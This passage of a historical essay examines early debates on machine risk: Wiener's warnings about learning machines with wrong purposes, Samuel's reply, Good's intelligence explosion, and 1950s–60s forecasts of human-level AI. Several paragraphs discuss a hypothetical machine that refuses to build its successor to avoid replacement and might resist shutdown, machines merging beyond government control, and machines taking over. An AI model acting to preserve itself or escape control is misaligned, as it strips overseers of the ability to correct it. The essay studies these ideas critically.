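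The switch also works the whole time, but the owner has no report comparing production with sales. The example therefore shows clearly how a stated purpose can differ from the real one, and how a switch can be useless to someone who lacks the information to know when to use it. It is a much weaker illustration of the danger of speed, because six months is a long time, and an owner who walked through the warehouse once a week would have noticed the bottles.

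### A war won on points

Wiener's other main example, in which speed matters more, was a learning machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons. He thought it quite possible that such machines would be used. One could not learn from experience as the checkers program did, because the nuclear wars needed to train it would probably wipe out humanity first. Its makers would have to train it on war games, as armies train officers. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win "a nominal victory on points" with a policy that destroys the country.

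Wiener returned to this in *God and Golem, Inc.* and asked why anyone would write such bad rules. War games, he said, have always lagged behind the facts, and nobody had experience of a war in which both sides used atomic weapons. Estimates of the damage were guesses, and the people making them had a stake in the answer. If nuclear war could only be self-destructive, he pointed out, generals and missile companies would have lost much of their reason for existing. People who guessed that the country would survive could also claim to be patriotic. He expected many of them to repeat the mistake of the father in "The Monkey's Paw", who wished for a sum of money without adding that his son must live.

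That addition improves the argument because people in the war room have reasons to get the purpose wrong, and more careful programming will not remove those reasons. The wrong purpose in the bottle factory is an oversight that an intelligent owner might avoid.

### The intelligent slave

Wiener also made a more ambitious claim in his 1960 article, under the heading "Man and Slave". He argued that people want a slave to be both intelligent, so as to be useful, and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience "do not go together". He imagined a clever Greek philosopher owned by a less intelligent Roman, and thought the slave must often have dominated his master. He concluded that as machines work at higher levels, the dominance of the machine that Samuel Butler had foreseen comes nearer.

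The Greek slave may have wanted his freedom, or at least an easier life, and manipulated his master to get it. That reading applies to machines only if they want things for themselves, which Wiener did not try to show. Alternatively, the master may have come to rely on advice he couldn't judge, until in practice he approved whatever the slave suggested. A machine could end up in the slave's position without wanting anything. The master's approval means less as he understands less, which is the same problem Wiener had raised about the designers of learning machines. But on this reading the slave has less power than the word "dominance" suggests, since the master could still ask for a second opinion or sell him.

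### Samuel's refutation

Samuel published a reply in *Science* on September 16, 1960, and called it a refutation. In its central passage, preserved in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic, and "does not possess a will". He argued that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in. Any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's, specified in advance, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules that the programmer also specified. He thought that anyone who denied this had to either believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

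This is a stronger reply than the old claim that machines only do as they are told, because it accounts for learning. Samuel knew that his program's weights were no longer the ones he had started with, but he had chosen the features, the goal of winning, and the rule for changing the weights. When the program gave more weight to command of the board, it did so because that helped it achieve the goal he had set. Hours of learning had produced no sign of any other aim. The program did not try to win by distracting its opponent or to avoid being switched off, and nothing in its rules could have led it to.

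Samuel extended the point to much more capable machines in the interview material that Burck used for *Fortune*. He expected programs that would modify their own rules, modify the way they modified them, and even design a second, more powerful machine. But someone would have to show the machine how to do each of these things, he argued, and people would need still greater understanding to do that, so they would stay on top. He said his checkers program won because of its memory, accuracy and speed, not because it knew anything people could not know.

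Samuel allowed one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that might act independently of its makers. He thought building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. *Fortune* supported him with other people's estimate that copying the brain, at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection, would cost over $1 quintillion. The article's own figures give a much lower total. Ten billion cells at 5 cents each come to $500 million, and an average of 100 connections per cell at 1 cent each adds $10 billion. The total would reach $1 quintillion only if every cell were connected to every other. The estimate is therefore too high by a factor of nearly a hundred million and does not support Samuel's odds.

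### Does Wiener's argument need a machine with a will?

Wiener's bottle factory has no will, but its owner still goes bankrupt. Samuel's own account of a machine's aims fits this case very well. The owner specified maximum output, and the machine derived from that the subsidiary aim of filling the warehouse. Every aim can come from the programmer and still lead to a result the programmer would have badly wanted to avoid. Samuel showed where a machine's aims come from, but Wiener was asking whether people state their aims correctly, and what happens if they don't and cannot step in.

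Wiener had already more or less accepted Samuel's premise in the 1954 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, where he wrote that the danger "is not from the machine itself but from what man makes of it". Both men thought the fault would lie with people, but only Samuel found this reassuring.

Samuel has the stronger argument wherever Wiener relied on the genie. Wiener's remarks about possible "defiance", slaves who resist, and dominance all imply a machine that opposes its owner, but he never explained what would make it do so. The unexpected behavior of learning programs doesn't explain it, since Samuel's program did unexpected things for years, all of them aimed at winning at checkers.

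Neither Wiener nor Samuel was quite right about what people "put in" to a machine. Wiener replied in *God and Golem, Inc.* that a programmer may, in a sense, build in all of a machine's intelligence without having foreseen all of its habits. Otherwise Samuel should have had no difficulty beating his own program. But as Samuel himself said, a person can know exactly how a machine works and still lose to it, because it can do the calculation in seconds and the person can't. That explanation is consistent with Samuel's claim that the machine had no mysterious knowledge. It also provides the example Wiener's argument most needed, a machine whose maker understands its rules but cannot keep up with it.

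Samuel could have made another reply. Wiener's disaster requires a wrong purpose, a machine that acts too fast or irrevocably for correction, and nobody with the information to stop it. Engineers can work on all of these, for example by slowing the machine down, counting the stock in the warehouse, or keeping the machine away from missiles. This would not refute Wiener, because his warning applied only to a machine "with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere once we have started it". An outsider can check whether a given machine fits that description, but nobody could do the same with Mountbatten's warning about the conscience of mankind. Still, it does mean that Wiener's article warned about a way of using machines and gave little reason to think that people would be unable to avoid it.

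Samuel was not persuaded. In 1981, in comments on the paper *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he still contrasted the 1960 article with an earlier, more "level-headed" Wiener.

### Handles and human critics

*God and Golem, Inc.* appeared in 1964, the year Wiener died. The golem of the title is the clay figure that, in legend, a rabbi of Prague brought to life. Much of the book is about religion, but it also contains the precautions that the 1960 article mostly left out.

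Wiener wanted the feedback to go through people for as long as possible. People usually get what they want by checking intermediate results and turning back if those look wrong. They can't do this with a machine that nobody can inspect until it reaches the final goal. He said he would hate to ride in the first trial of a car steered by photoelectric cells unless there was a handle he could grab when it headed for a tree.

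Wiener was less impressed by "failsafe" devices, which are designed to fail harmlessly. A pump that breaks down by emptying itself is better than one that explodes. But the designer has to know which failure to guard against, and Wiener thought that the worst dangers might not be recognisable until they had arrived. He therefore considered failsafe devices possibly necessary but "most emphatically" not sufficient. This fits the rest of his argument, because somebody has to specify a failsafe device in advance, just as they specify the machine's main purpose, and they can leave out the same things.

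For tasks that have no clear measure of success, Wiener proposed keeping a person inside the system. Translation, unlike checkers, has no simple rules for judging success, and he doubted that linguists would be able to write any in the foreseeable future. He suggested having an expert translator act as critic, choosing among alternative versions of each sentence and teaching the machine by correcting it. The machine might later need only an occasional refresher course. He recommended keeping a person involved even more firmly for medical diagnosis, where he thought a closed, permanent policy would sooner or later kill many patients.

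A human critic is a reasonable answer to the bottle factory problem, but is harder to use with faster machines. A translator can read a sentence before passing it, while a critic in a missile system might have only minutes. Wiener also doubted that people would want the job. He described the "gadget worshiper", who likes machines partly because they take away personal responsibility for a terrible decision, and he expected the official who pushes the button in the next atomic war to ease his conscience this way.

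In the same book, he called overpopulation, not machines, "by far the most serious danger confronting mankind at the moment".

### Other reactions

Newspapers soon covered the dispute. Freethink reproduces a clipping headlined "Machines That Think Held Evil", beside a photograph of Wiener, and a 1960 page on which IBM experts assure readers that electronic brains are no threat to man's world. Neither is fair to its subject. Wiener had not called machines evil, and the machine in his best example only carried out its instructions.

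Two years later, Samuel (1962) restated his position for social scientists in *Artificial Intelligence*. He called the new field "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and described it as a serious attempt to find mechanical methods for problems that people should, in fairness, be able to delegate. Wiener was worried about that same delegation. Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, surveyed the attitudes behind such disputes in "Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines", which was included in the 1963 anthology *Computers and Thought*. Armer suggested treating intelligence as a continuum, so that people could ask how far along it machines had come instead of whether they could think. That would suit Wiener's argument, which never depended on a point at which machines begin to think.

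In October 1964 Burck wrote in *Fortune* that the public had three fears about computers: that they would cause mass unemployment, that they would become so intelligent that people felt inferior, and that their neat answers would tempt people to stop making important decisions themselves. He dismissed the fear of unemployment and gave most of his space to the fear about intelligence, but the third fear produced the most interesting exchange.

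The psychologist Ulric Neisser told the magazine that if machines really thought as people do, there would be no more reason to fear them than to fear people, but that they didn't. A human being has many motives at once, even while concentrating on one thing, whereas a computer works only on the problem it is assigned. A factory manager told to maximise output, for example, would still care about keeping his job and would mention the bottles. Neisser thought this narrow focus was harmless in technical work, where success is easy to define, but very serious in military, economic or moral decisions, where it isn't. He also noted that people expect a human decision maker to do the right thing in unexpected circumstances, while a computer can deal only with the situations its programmer anticipated. Samuel had offered the machine's lack of a will as a reason for calm, but Neisser worried because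 it lacked human motives.

David Johnson, of the University of Washington, and the psychologist Arthur Kobler had made a similar case in *Science*. One of their examples was a program that plots a new highway's route from physical factors and takes no account of how ugly the result will be. They also feared that military computers would react too quickly for the people nominally in charge to make any judgment, which was Wiener's point about speed. They asked that no mechanised system act on human affairs without "realistic human processing".

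*Fortune* conceded that only a fool would ignore this, but called it a one-sided case based on supposition instead of experience. It was right about the lack of experience, since nobody in 1964 could cite a learning machine that had carried out a wrong purpose on a large scale. Its other answers are weaker. It took the existence of the warnings as evidence that people would heed them, although newspapers had been leaving out the inconvenient parts of such warnings since Mountbatten's speech. It also argued that competition would protect business, because a company that left its judgment to a machine would be vulnerable to smarter rivals. That is probably true of bottle factories, where one owner goes bankrupt and the others learn to check their stock. But this protection depends on the failure being small enough for others to learn from, and a nuclear war started by a machine would not be.

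## Good on machines that design better machines, 1959 to 1970

Arthur Samuel expected programs to design machines more powerful than the ones they ran on, but he was sure people would stay on top, because someone would have to show the machine how. I. J. Good concluded the opposite. He argued that if a machine could design machines better than people can, it would produce a better designer, which would produce an even better one, and people would soon fall far behind. He called this an "intelligence explosion".

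Good was a British statistician who broke German codes during the war. The IEEE Computer Society counts him among the seven people who helped design the second version of Colossus, a secret electronic code-breaking machine. Barrat writes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that Good and Turing were already discussing intelligent machines at the code-breaking centre. Good was also an early Bayesian, a statistician who treats a probability as a degree of belief and revises it as evidence comes in. That may be why he put error ranges on guesses that others stated without them.

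### A remark in a book review

In 1962 Good traced the idea to a book review he had written eleven years earlier (Good, 1951, in *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books*). The book was about calculating machines, and its author was Hartree, the persistent critic of the phrase "electronic brain". Hartree now had an open mind about whether machines might one day "think for themselves", which Good took to mean handling symbols in an unpredictable but useful way. Good thought this was a matter of finding the right program and putting some random numbers in the machine's store, so even a machine designed before 1948 could presumably do it. He added that a machine would probably go from being man's intellectual inferior to being his superior if it "could do its own programming".

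Good had picked out the ability that mattered to him, which is much narrower than general intelligence. He did not yet mention machines building their successors or say how fast anything would happen.

### An explosion at the end of a lecture

Good described the explosion in a lecture at IBM's research laboratory on December 17, 1958. Most of the printed version, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), is about the perceptron, a network of artificial neurons that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt hoped would sort visual patterns. An experimenter trains a perceptron by strengthening the parts that contribute to right answers. Good doubted Rosenblatt's theorems but liked the approach, because it might let engineers copy the brain's structure without understanding it. He argued that a large enough network with random connections would already contain every circuit it would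 need.

On the last page Good supposed that somebody had built a machine that was "good enough", perhaps for $100 million. Its owners could set it to design an even better machine, and at that point an "explosion" would "clearly occur". People would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines, and nobody would need to work.

Good also thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to a "critical size". If so, the world would go very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones. He therefore thought it especially important to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers in the meantime, since this would lengthen the transition and give people "a chance to adapt". This is the most practical precaution in any of his early texts, and an unusual one, because it recommends more research on artificial intelligence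 to make its arrival less sudden.

### The chain of premises

The best-known version of the argument takes up a few lines of a long article, mostly about memory and meaning in the brain. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
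2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would be far behind.

The third step is sound if people designed the first machine and it is a better designer than they are, because it should then be able to improve on its own design. But Good defined the machine as surpassing any one person, however clever, and no one person would have built it. A machine could be a better designer than any living engineer and still be a worse one than the thousands of engineers whose combined work over decades produced it. Good partly answered this in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) by noting that machines could exchange information so quickly that they would act as one, whereas human committees have to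 use "the slow medium of speech". That helps if there are many such machines, or if one can do the work of many people.

The fourth step needs much more support, because it depends on how much each machine improves on the last. If the first machine has an ability of 100 on some scale and each machine designs a successor that is 20% better, the tenth successor scores 619. If instead the first redesign adds 20 points and each later one adds half as much as the one before, every machine still designs a better one, but none ever reaches 140. Good's premises are true in both cases, though only the first looks anything like an explosion.

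The time each redesign takes matters as much as the size of the improvement. If the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of them fit into two years. If each takes twice as long as the one before, because the easy improvements come first, ten redesigns take 1,023 years. Somebody also has to pay for and build each new machine before it can design the next. Good's 1962 version deals with part of this by having people ask the first machine for "a far more economical and larger machine", which assumes that ability can rise while costs fall.

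### From a lizard to Newton

Good based his expectation of large returns mainly on a comparison with animals. In 1962 he wrote that a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only a million of them in human form. He concluded that the hard part is to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would then cost many times more, and a further "small percentage increase" in cost would produce a baby Newton. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it for a better design.

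In 1965 Good used the same idea to answer the computer scientist B. V. Bowden, who had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the price.

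Newton's brain was built much like anyone else's, so the comparison shows that a small physical difference can go with a large intellectual one. But nobody has seen a brain far better than Newton's, so we can't conclude that the next step up would take an equally small change. Good's figures also count against the idea that more neurons reliably bring more intelligence. He reported that a whale has about three times as many neurons as a person, and joked that some whales might be ultraintelligent. In 1959 he had said that chimpanzees have almost as many cortical neurons as people do.

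Good was more open about such doubts in 1962 than his "unquestionably" suggests. He wrote that machines might turn out to be "merely fantastically useful" for finding information, translating, and writing uninspired music and poetry. If their intelligence had such a ceiling, he thought the main hope for explosive progress would lie in specially bred human geniuses. In a note, he wondered whether a brain above a certain size would have organisational problems it could not overcome and become "mentally unbalanced", as firms and countries can. But he thought there were better explanations for why people are not cleverer, such as the limit on how heavy a head the body can carry, and he called it "odds on" that machines had no ceiling.

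One of the book's editors objected, in brackets after Good's text, that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make progress on them. The editor's example, psychical research, was a poor one, but the objection is serious. If designing the next machine depends on slow experiments, a designer who thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait for the results.

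### Von Neumann's "singularity"

Writers on the intelligence explosion sometimes trace the idea to John von Neumann. The evidence is one sentence in an obituary by his friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue.

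In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving in the ordinary way, as 1/x does at zero. Von Neumann was apparently describing a curve that gets steeper and steeper. He may well have had computers in mind, since he had helped to design them, but Ulam mentions neither computers nor intelligent machines in his account of the conversation. Vinge used the same word for the creation of superhuman intelligence, but in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* he thought von Neumann meant "normal progress".

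Good described a mechanism in which the product of the research takes over the research. Von Neumann, as Ulam reports him, gave no mechanism. Good's claim can therefore fail in specific ways, for instance if returns shrink. It is harder to say what would count against von Neumann's remark that history seems to be approaching a point beyond which it cannot go on as before. Ulam also wrote that von Neumann's guesses about the events leading to the Second World War were mostly "amazingly correct", but that after the war he thought another calamity extremely likely almost at once, and it did not come.

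### Serving people, and the machine that would not be replaced

Good's remarks about safety are brief and scattered. In 1959 he wrote that the explosion might lead to a Utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. He concluded that the important thing would be to give them "the aim of serving human beings", but he did not suggest how. Wiener's bottle factory example, published a year later, shows why that is a large omission, since the factory's owner also thought he had given the machine an aim that served him.

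By 1962 Good was treating machines' aims as mostly an engineering detail. When people said machines could have no motives because they feel neither pleasure nor pain, he replied that a homing missile behaves as if it had motives. This is a good answer to Samuel's point that a machine has no will, because a missile can reach its target without one.

He then considered a selfish machine that declines to design a better one because it doesn't want to be replaced. His solution was to let it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. That restarts the explosion, but it also makes a selfish machine steadily more capable. A machine that cares enough about its own survival to refuse an order to build its successor might also resist anyone who tried to switch it off.

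Good also wanted there eventually to be only one of these "futuristic oracles", under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If the first two appeared in America and Russia, he supposed that they would hold a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and decide to connect themselves into a single machine. He called this "a possible route to world government". It is hard to tell how much of this is a joke, since the passage ends with "Oracles of the world unite!" But two machines that could decide to merge without asking their governments would not be under anyone's control, and Good did not explain why they would then obey the United Nations. By contrast, in Dennis Feltham Jones's 1966 novel *Colossus*, as Muehlhauser (2012) summarises it, the two superpowers race to build superintelligent computers, and one of the machines improves itself enough to take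 control of the planet.

In his most famous sentence, Good wrote in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, as long as it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat complains that people who quote the sentence often leave out this safety condition.

Under Good's proviso, people would learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, so they would have to trust it before they had a method of control. Its advice on control would be worth very little if it weren't docile, and useful but less urgently needed if it were. A docile first machine could still help people control later ones, which may be what Good meant. In that case nearly everything depends on the first machine's aims, and the part of the problem he most needed to work out was the one he touched on in his 1959 remark about serving human beings.

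### Why Good wanted the machine early

The 1965 article opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." This claim seems to belong to a different argument, and Good barely defended it. He wrote later in the article that the machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and that machines might solve the social problems they created as well as those created by "microbes and men".

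Good's sentence could be true only if the dangers people already faced were so great that waiting was worse than building the machine, and if the machine was docile and able to remove those dangers. Making it docile would take time, and building it early would leave less time to do so. Good did not discuss this conflict, although he called the whole subject "very real and urgent".

An economist had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100 billion to the world. Good valued an ultraintelligent machine at a million times as much, or one "megakeynes". He doubted that anyone would provide more than a thousandth of a keynes, £100 million, to build it. On those figures, the project breaks even if it has one chance in a billion of succeeding. But Good also said that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the machine might be worth minus a megakeynes, and added that the human race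 might become redundant. The project's expected value is then negative if disaster is even slightly more likely than success, so the calculation can't settle whether to build the machine when nobody knows which is more likely.

### Four dates

Good gave dates for all this in four texts, which Muehlhauser (2016) lists in a study of past AI forecasts.

| Text | What Good expected | When | Years ahead |
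|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | "A really useful artificial brain" | 1972 to 1989, with 1979 as the middle | 13 to 30 |
| 1962 | The explosion in science | 1978 | 16 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More likely than not by 2000 | Up to 35 |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004, with 1994 as the middle | 14 to 34 |

For the 1959 forecast, Good took 20 years and multiplied or divided it by 1½, which gave a range of about 13 to 30 years. It makes sense for the range to extend further above 20 than below it, because projects can overrun by more years than they can save. The forecast is hard to grade because Good was guessing how long the work would take "if it is done during the next 100 years", which he thought more likely than not. He could still have defended it after the range ran out in 1989, because he had allowed for the possibility that nobody would build the machine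 by 2059.

By 1965 Good can hardly still have expected the explosion in 1978, because in his article that year he expected that by about 1980 the feats of people working closely with computers would encourage "large grants for further development". His 1965 statement alone does not show that he had changed his mind, since someone who expects a machine in 1978 also thinks it more likely than not by 2000. In 1970 he put the middle of his range at 1994, sixteen years later than the date he had given eight years before.

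The dates Good gave in 1962, 1965 and 1970 all failed as forecasts of an ultraintelligent machine. The latest of these ranges ended in 2004, when no machine far surpassed every person in all intellectual activities. The failures are not independent, because Good was revising the same guess.

### Counting neurons

In 1962 Good estimated the cost at 10^(8.7 ± 1) dollars, or about $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion. He explained that the estimate was so high because the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain, has some 10 billion neurons, each with perhaps a hundred branches called dendrites. The middle figure works out to 5 cents per neuron. He thought $500 million might be too high, since future electronic components would run about a million times as fast as a neuron.

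By 1965 Good was much less optimistic about the price. He wrote that $100 billion might be enough to simulate all the neurons of a brain at $10 each, 200 times the cost per neuron implied by his earlier estimate. The thousandth of a keynes he thought a backer might offer, about $280 million at the exchange rate of the time, would have paid for less than 0.3% of the neurons.

Good's estimate of the number of neurons was reasonable. He used 10 billion in 1959, and Muehlhauser gives the modern figure for the whole brain as 86 billion. An error of that size would still fall just within the factor of ten that Good allowed on the cost. His figures for the connections between neurons were less reliable. In 1965 he wrote that each neuron had thousands of synapses, the junctions where one cell signals to another, and mentioned that a speaker at a recent meeting had put the number at 300,000.

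More accurate counts would not have given Good a better date, because they measure how big a machine might have to be, not how long people would take to discover how to make it work. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in a 1963 article quoted by Muehlhauser that even with ten billion circuit elements, nobody would know how to connect them to simulate a brain. Good hoped that training would do much of the connecting. He proposed that each artificial synapse should have a few possible strengths, with a small chance of moving up a step whenever it contributed to a success and a small chance of moving down if it went unused for a while. He wanted the chances to be small so that the machine would not change too quickly to be useful. This was a proposal for an experiment, and he had no results to help him estimate how many years the training would take. He offered the 1978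 date tentatively, introducing it with the words "For what it is worth".

### Did Good change his mind about survival?

Good was more worried by 1970. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970), he stressed the promise and the dangers of an ultraintelligent machine, and suggested forming an association to deal with the dangers. He still hoped computers could help in world politics, and discussed a proposal for "press-button peace" based on computerised international cooperation.

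The evidence that Good later reversed his claim about survival comes from Barrat, who visited Good's friends in Virginia after Good died in 2009. Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant for many years, remembered that he had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. She then found a short third-person autobiography that he had written when the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award in 1998. In it, Good quoted the opening sentence of the 1965 article, said that he had written it during the Cold War, and added that he "now suspects" that "survival" should be "extinction". He thought that international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

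This is good evidence, since Barrat quotes the document and Pendleton remembered the change before she found it. But calling the change a U-turn, as Barrat does, is a little too strong. Good had mentioned extermination in 1959 and an uncertain sign in 1965, so he had never thought the machine was safe. He changed his mind about which outcome was more likely, and "suspects" is a cautious word from someone who spent his career attaching probabilities to his beliefs. His reason is also the reverse of his 1962 expectation that rival machines in America and Russia would agree to merge.

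## When the founders of AI expected human-level machines, 1955 to 1970

Good's guess of 1978 was not unusual for its time. Several founders of artificial intelligence expected human-level machine intelligence, meaning a machine that can do the intellectual work of an average adult, within a few decades. They didn't use that term. Herbert Simon wrote about work "that a man can do" and Marvin Minsky about "compartments of intellect", so judging their predictions requires first deciding what each man was predicting. Some of the sentences still quoted mean less than they seem to, and at least one was probably made up.

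### A summer at Dartmouth

The field took its name from a plan for the summer of 1956. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and colleagues, 1955) called for ten men to spend two months trying to find out how to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve kinds of problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth College, made the proposal with Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon.

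They thought a carefully chosen group could make "a significant advance" on one or more of these problems in that time. This is a modest claim, because progress on a single problem would have satisfied it and they set no date for a machine as able as a person. It is also nearly impossible to grade, since they didn't say how large an advance would count as significant.

McCarthy and colleagues allowed that existing computers might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but they thought the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs" that took full advantage of the machines they had. This view helps explain their optimism, because a good idea might come soon, without any wait for better hardware. It also makes a date very hard to estimate, since nobody can plot the progress of ideas against time as an engineer can plot the speed of computers.

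McCarthy evidently hoped for more than the proposal promised. In 2006 he said the workshop had disappointed him mainly because "AI is harder than we thought", according to a history of the field that Muehlhauser cites.

### Four predictions for 1967

Simon, an economist and political scientist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, announced the most specific forecasts of the period on November 14, 1957. He spoke in Pittsburgh at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America, whose members used mathematics to plan things like production schedules. He had prepared the speech with Allen Newell of the RAND Corporation, and they published it under both names as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958).

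Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) quotes at length from a talk by Simon. He told his audience that their methods worked only on well-structured problems, those that can be stated in numbers and solved by a known calculation. Most business decisions are not like that. An executive drafting a sick-leave policy, for example, is looking for words rather than numbers. People handle such problems with heuristics, rules of thumb that usually shorten the search for an answer but don't guarantee one. Simon said that he and his colleagues now had the elements of a theory of how people do this, and could program a computer to do it too.

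He then made four predictions, each for "within ten years".

| Prediction for November 1967 | What would settle it | What people could still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| A computer is world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | A title match | How good the computer is, if the rules keep it out |
| A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | A published proof of a result that nobody had stated before | Whether the theorem is important |
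| A computer writes music that critics accept as having "considerable aesthetic value" | The critics' verdict | Which critics, and whether they know who composed it |
| Most theories in psychology take the form of computer programs or "qualitative statements" | A count of theories | What counts as a theory |

The chess prediction is the easiest to grade. It missed by thirty years, since a computer first beat the world champion in a match in 1997. The music prediction was less ambitious than it seems. The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois was already composing music, which Simon believed was in the counterpoint of the Renaissance composer Palestrina, and a competent judge had told him that the result was "aesthetically interesting". In the prediction about psychology, "qualitative statements" must mean statements about programs, because otherwise most of the psychology of 1957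 would already have qualified.

On Chessprogramming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* page, a chess player who heard the speech remembers laughing at the forecast because he "knew too much about chess". He had read about the program behind it, by Newell, Simon and their RAND colleague J. C. Shaw. He remembers the speech as a presidential address and wrongly dates it to 1956, but there is no reason to doubt that he laughed.

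Simon followed the four predictions with a broader one. He said there were already machines "that think, that learn, and that create", and that in "a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. This prediction comes closest to a forecast of human-level machines, but it has no date. Simon's ten-year deadline applied only to the four narrower predictions. Muehlhauser finds the broader prediction's meaning unclear but reads it as suggesting a few decades.

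### Why they expected so much

The founders expected human-level machines partly because the early programs worked. The Logic Theorist, by Newell, Shaw and Simon, found proofs of theorems. Checking a proof is routine, as Simon pointed out, but finding one is the part of a mathematician's work that people call creative. Another program learned to tell pictures of the letter A from pictures of an O. One manufacturer's computer designed small electric motors from the customer's specifications, and another machine played "a pretty fair game of checkers". Simon warned that such examples were "still very few", but he extrapolated from them and from how quickly they had appeared.

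The founders also expected to understand human thinking soon. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) wanted a theory that would predict how a person performs on a task and explain the mental processes involved. A program could serve as such a theory if it solved the problem by the same steps as a person, and whatever psychologists learned about people would help to write the next program. Each success therefore seemed to advance both AI and psychology. But a program can reach the right answer by steps that no person would take, and then it advances only AI. One historian of the field, whom Muehlhauser quotes, writes that the earliest researchers saw their ignorance of human thought as a minor problem, which most expected to overcome in "a matter of years".

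According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024), Newell worked increasingly on the "limitations and inflexibilities" that kept models such as the Logic Theorist, the chess program and a more ambitious successor, the General Problem Solver, from becoming a general theory of the mind. He was still describing progress towards that theory in his last book, in 1990.

Edward Feigenbaum, an early AI researcher, and the historian Pamela McCorduck recalled in 1983 that the young scientists of the 1950s and 1960s regarded great chess as the core of human intellectual behaviour. These scientists believed the principles behind it would work everywhere else, so a forecast about chess became a forecast about intelligence in general. Feigenbaum and McCorduck also gave the obvious objection that many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional and many brilliant people play mediocre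 chess.

### "Any work that a man can do"

In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People often quote this as a forecast of human-level machines by 1980. Muehlhauser reprints the surrounding passage and argues that the forecast is less clear than it looks, because Simon expected people to keep an advantage over machines in many jobs.

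The advantage Simon had in mind was comparative advantage, an idea from economics. If a machine can process 100 invoices or dig 4 metres of trench in rough ground in an hour, while a man can process 5 invoices or dig 2 metres, the machine is better at both jobs. But in the time it takes to dig one metre, the machine could process 25 invoices, while the man could process only 2.5. A firm without enough machines for all the work should therefore use them for the invoices and have the man dig the trench.

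So people can keep a comparative advantage even when machines are better at everything. Simon begins his sentence about ability with "Technologically" and the next one, about the jobs people would keep, with "Economically". The context greatly softens his forecast about employment but does little to soften his forecast about what machines could do, and it seems fair to hold him to the 1980 date on that.

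Muehlhauser still has a point, because Simon's list of the jobs people would keep is strange for someone who expected machines to do any kind of work. It includes moving earth, face-to-face services and "some kinds of nonprogrammed problem solving". The last sounds like the ill-structured problems that, according to his 1957 speech, computers had begun to solve. Simon may have thought that machines would manage such work by 1980, but only slowly or at great cost. He called his analysis of future occupations "armchair" work.

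### Minsky and McCarthy

Minsky, then 33, wrote in 1961 that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence", and he believed that Simon's group agreed. He went further than Simon had by suggesting that machines could become more intelligent than people, but because he wrote "may", his prediction could not be proved wrong. If "our lifetime" meant his own, the period ended with his death in 2016.

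By 1967 Minsky was more confident. He pointed to machines that played games and learned to play them, handled non-numerical mathematics, and dealt with expressions in ordinary language. He was "convinced" that within a generation few compartments of intellect would "remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997. "Few" and "substantially" are vague, but the forecast was still wrong, because machines in 1997 could not do most kinds of intellectual work.

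The evidence about McCarthy is second-hand. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project 25 years earlier, in 1963, with the goal of building "a fully intelligent machine in a decade". In 1977 a reporter quoted McCarthy as expecting to wait "five to 500 years", since the work needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. That range runs from 1982 to 2477, so the prediction could hardly be proved wrong. Muehlhauser found no earlier trace of this caution and guesses that McCarthy started out about as optimistic as Simon and Minsky. McCarthy's remark in 2006 about Dartmouth supports that guess.

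### The quotation in *Life*

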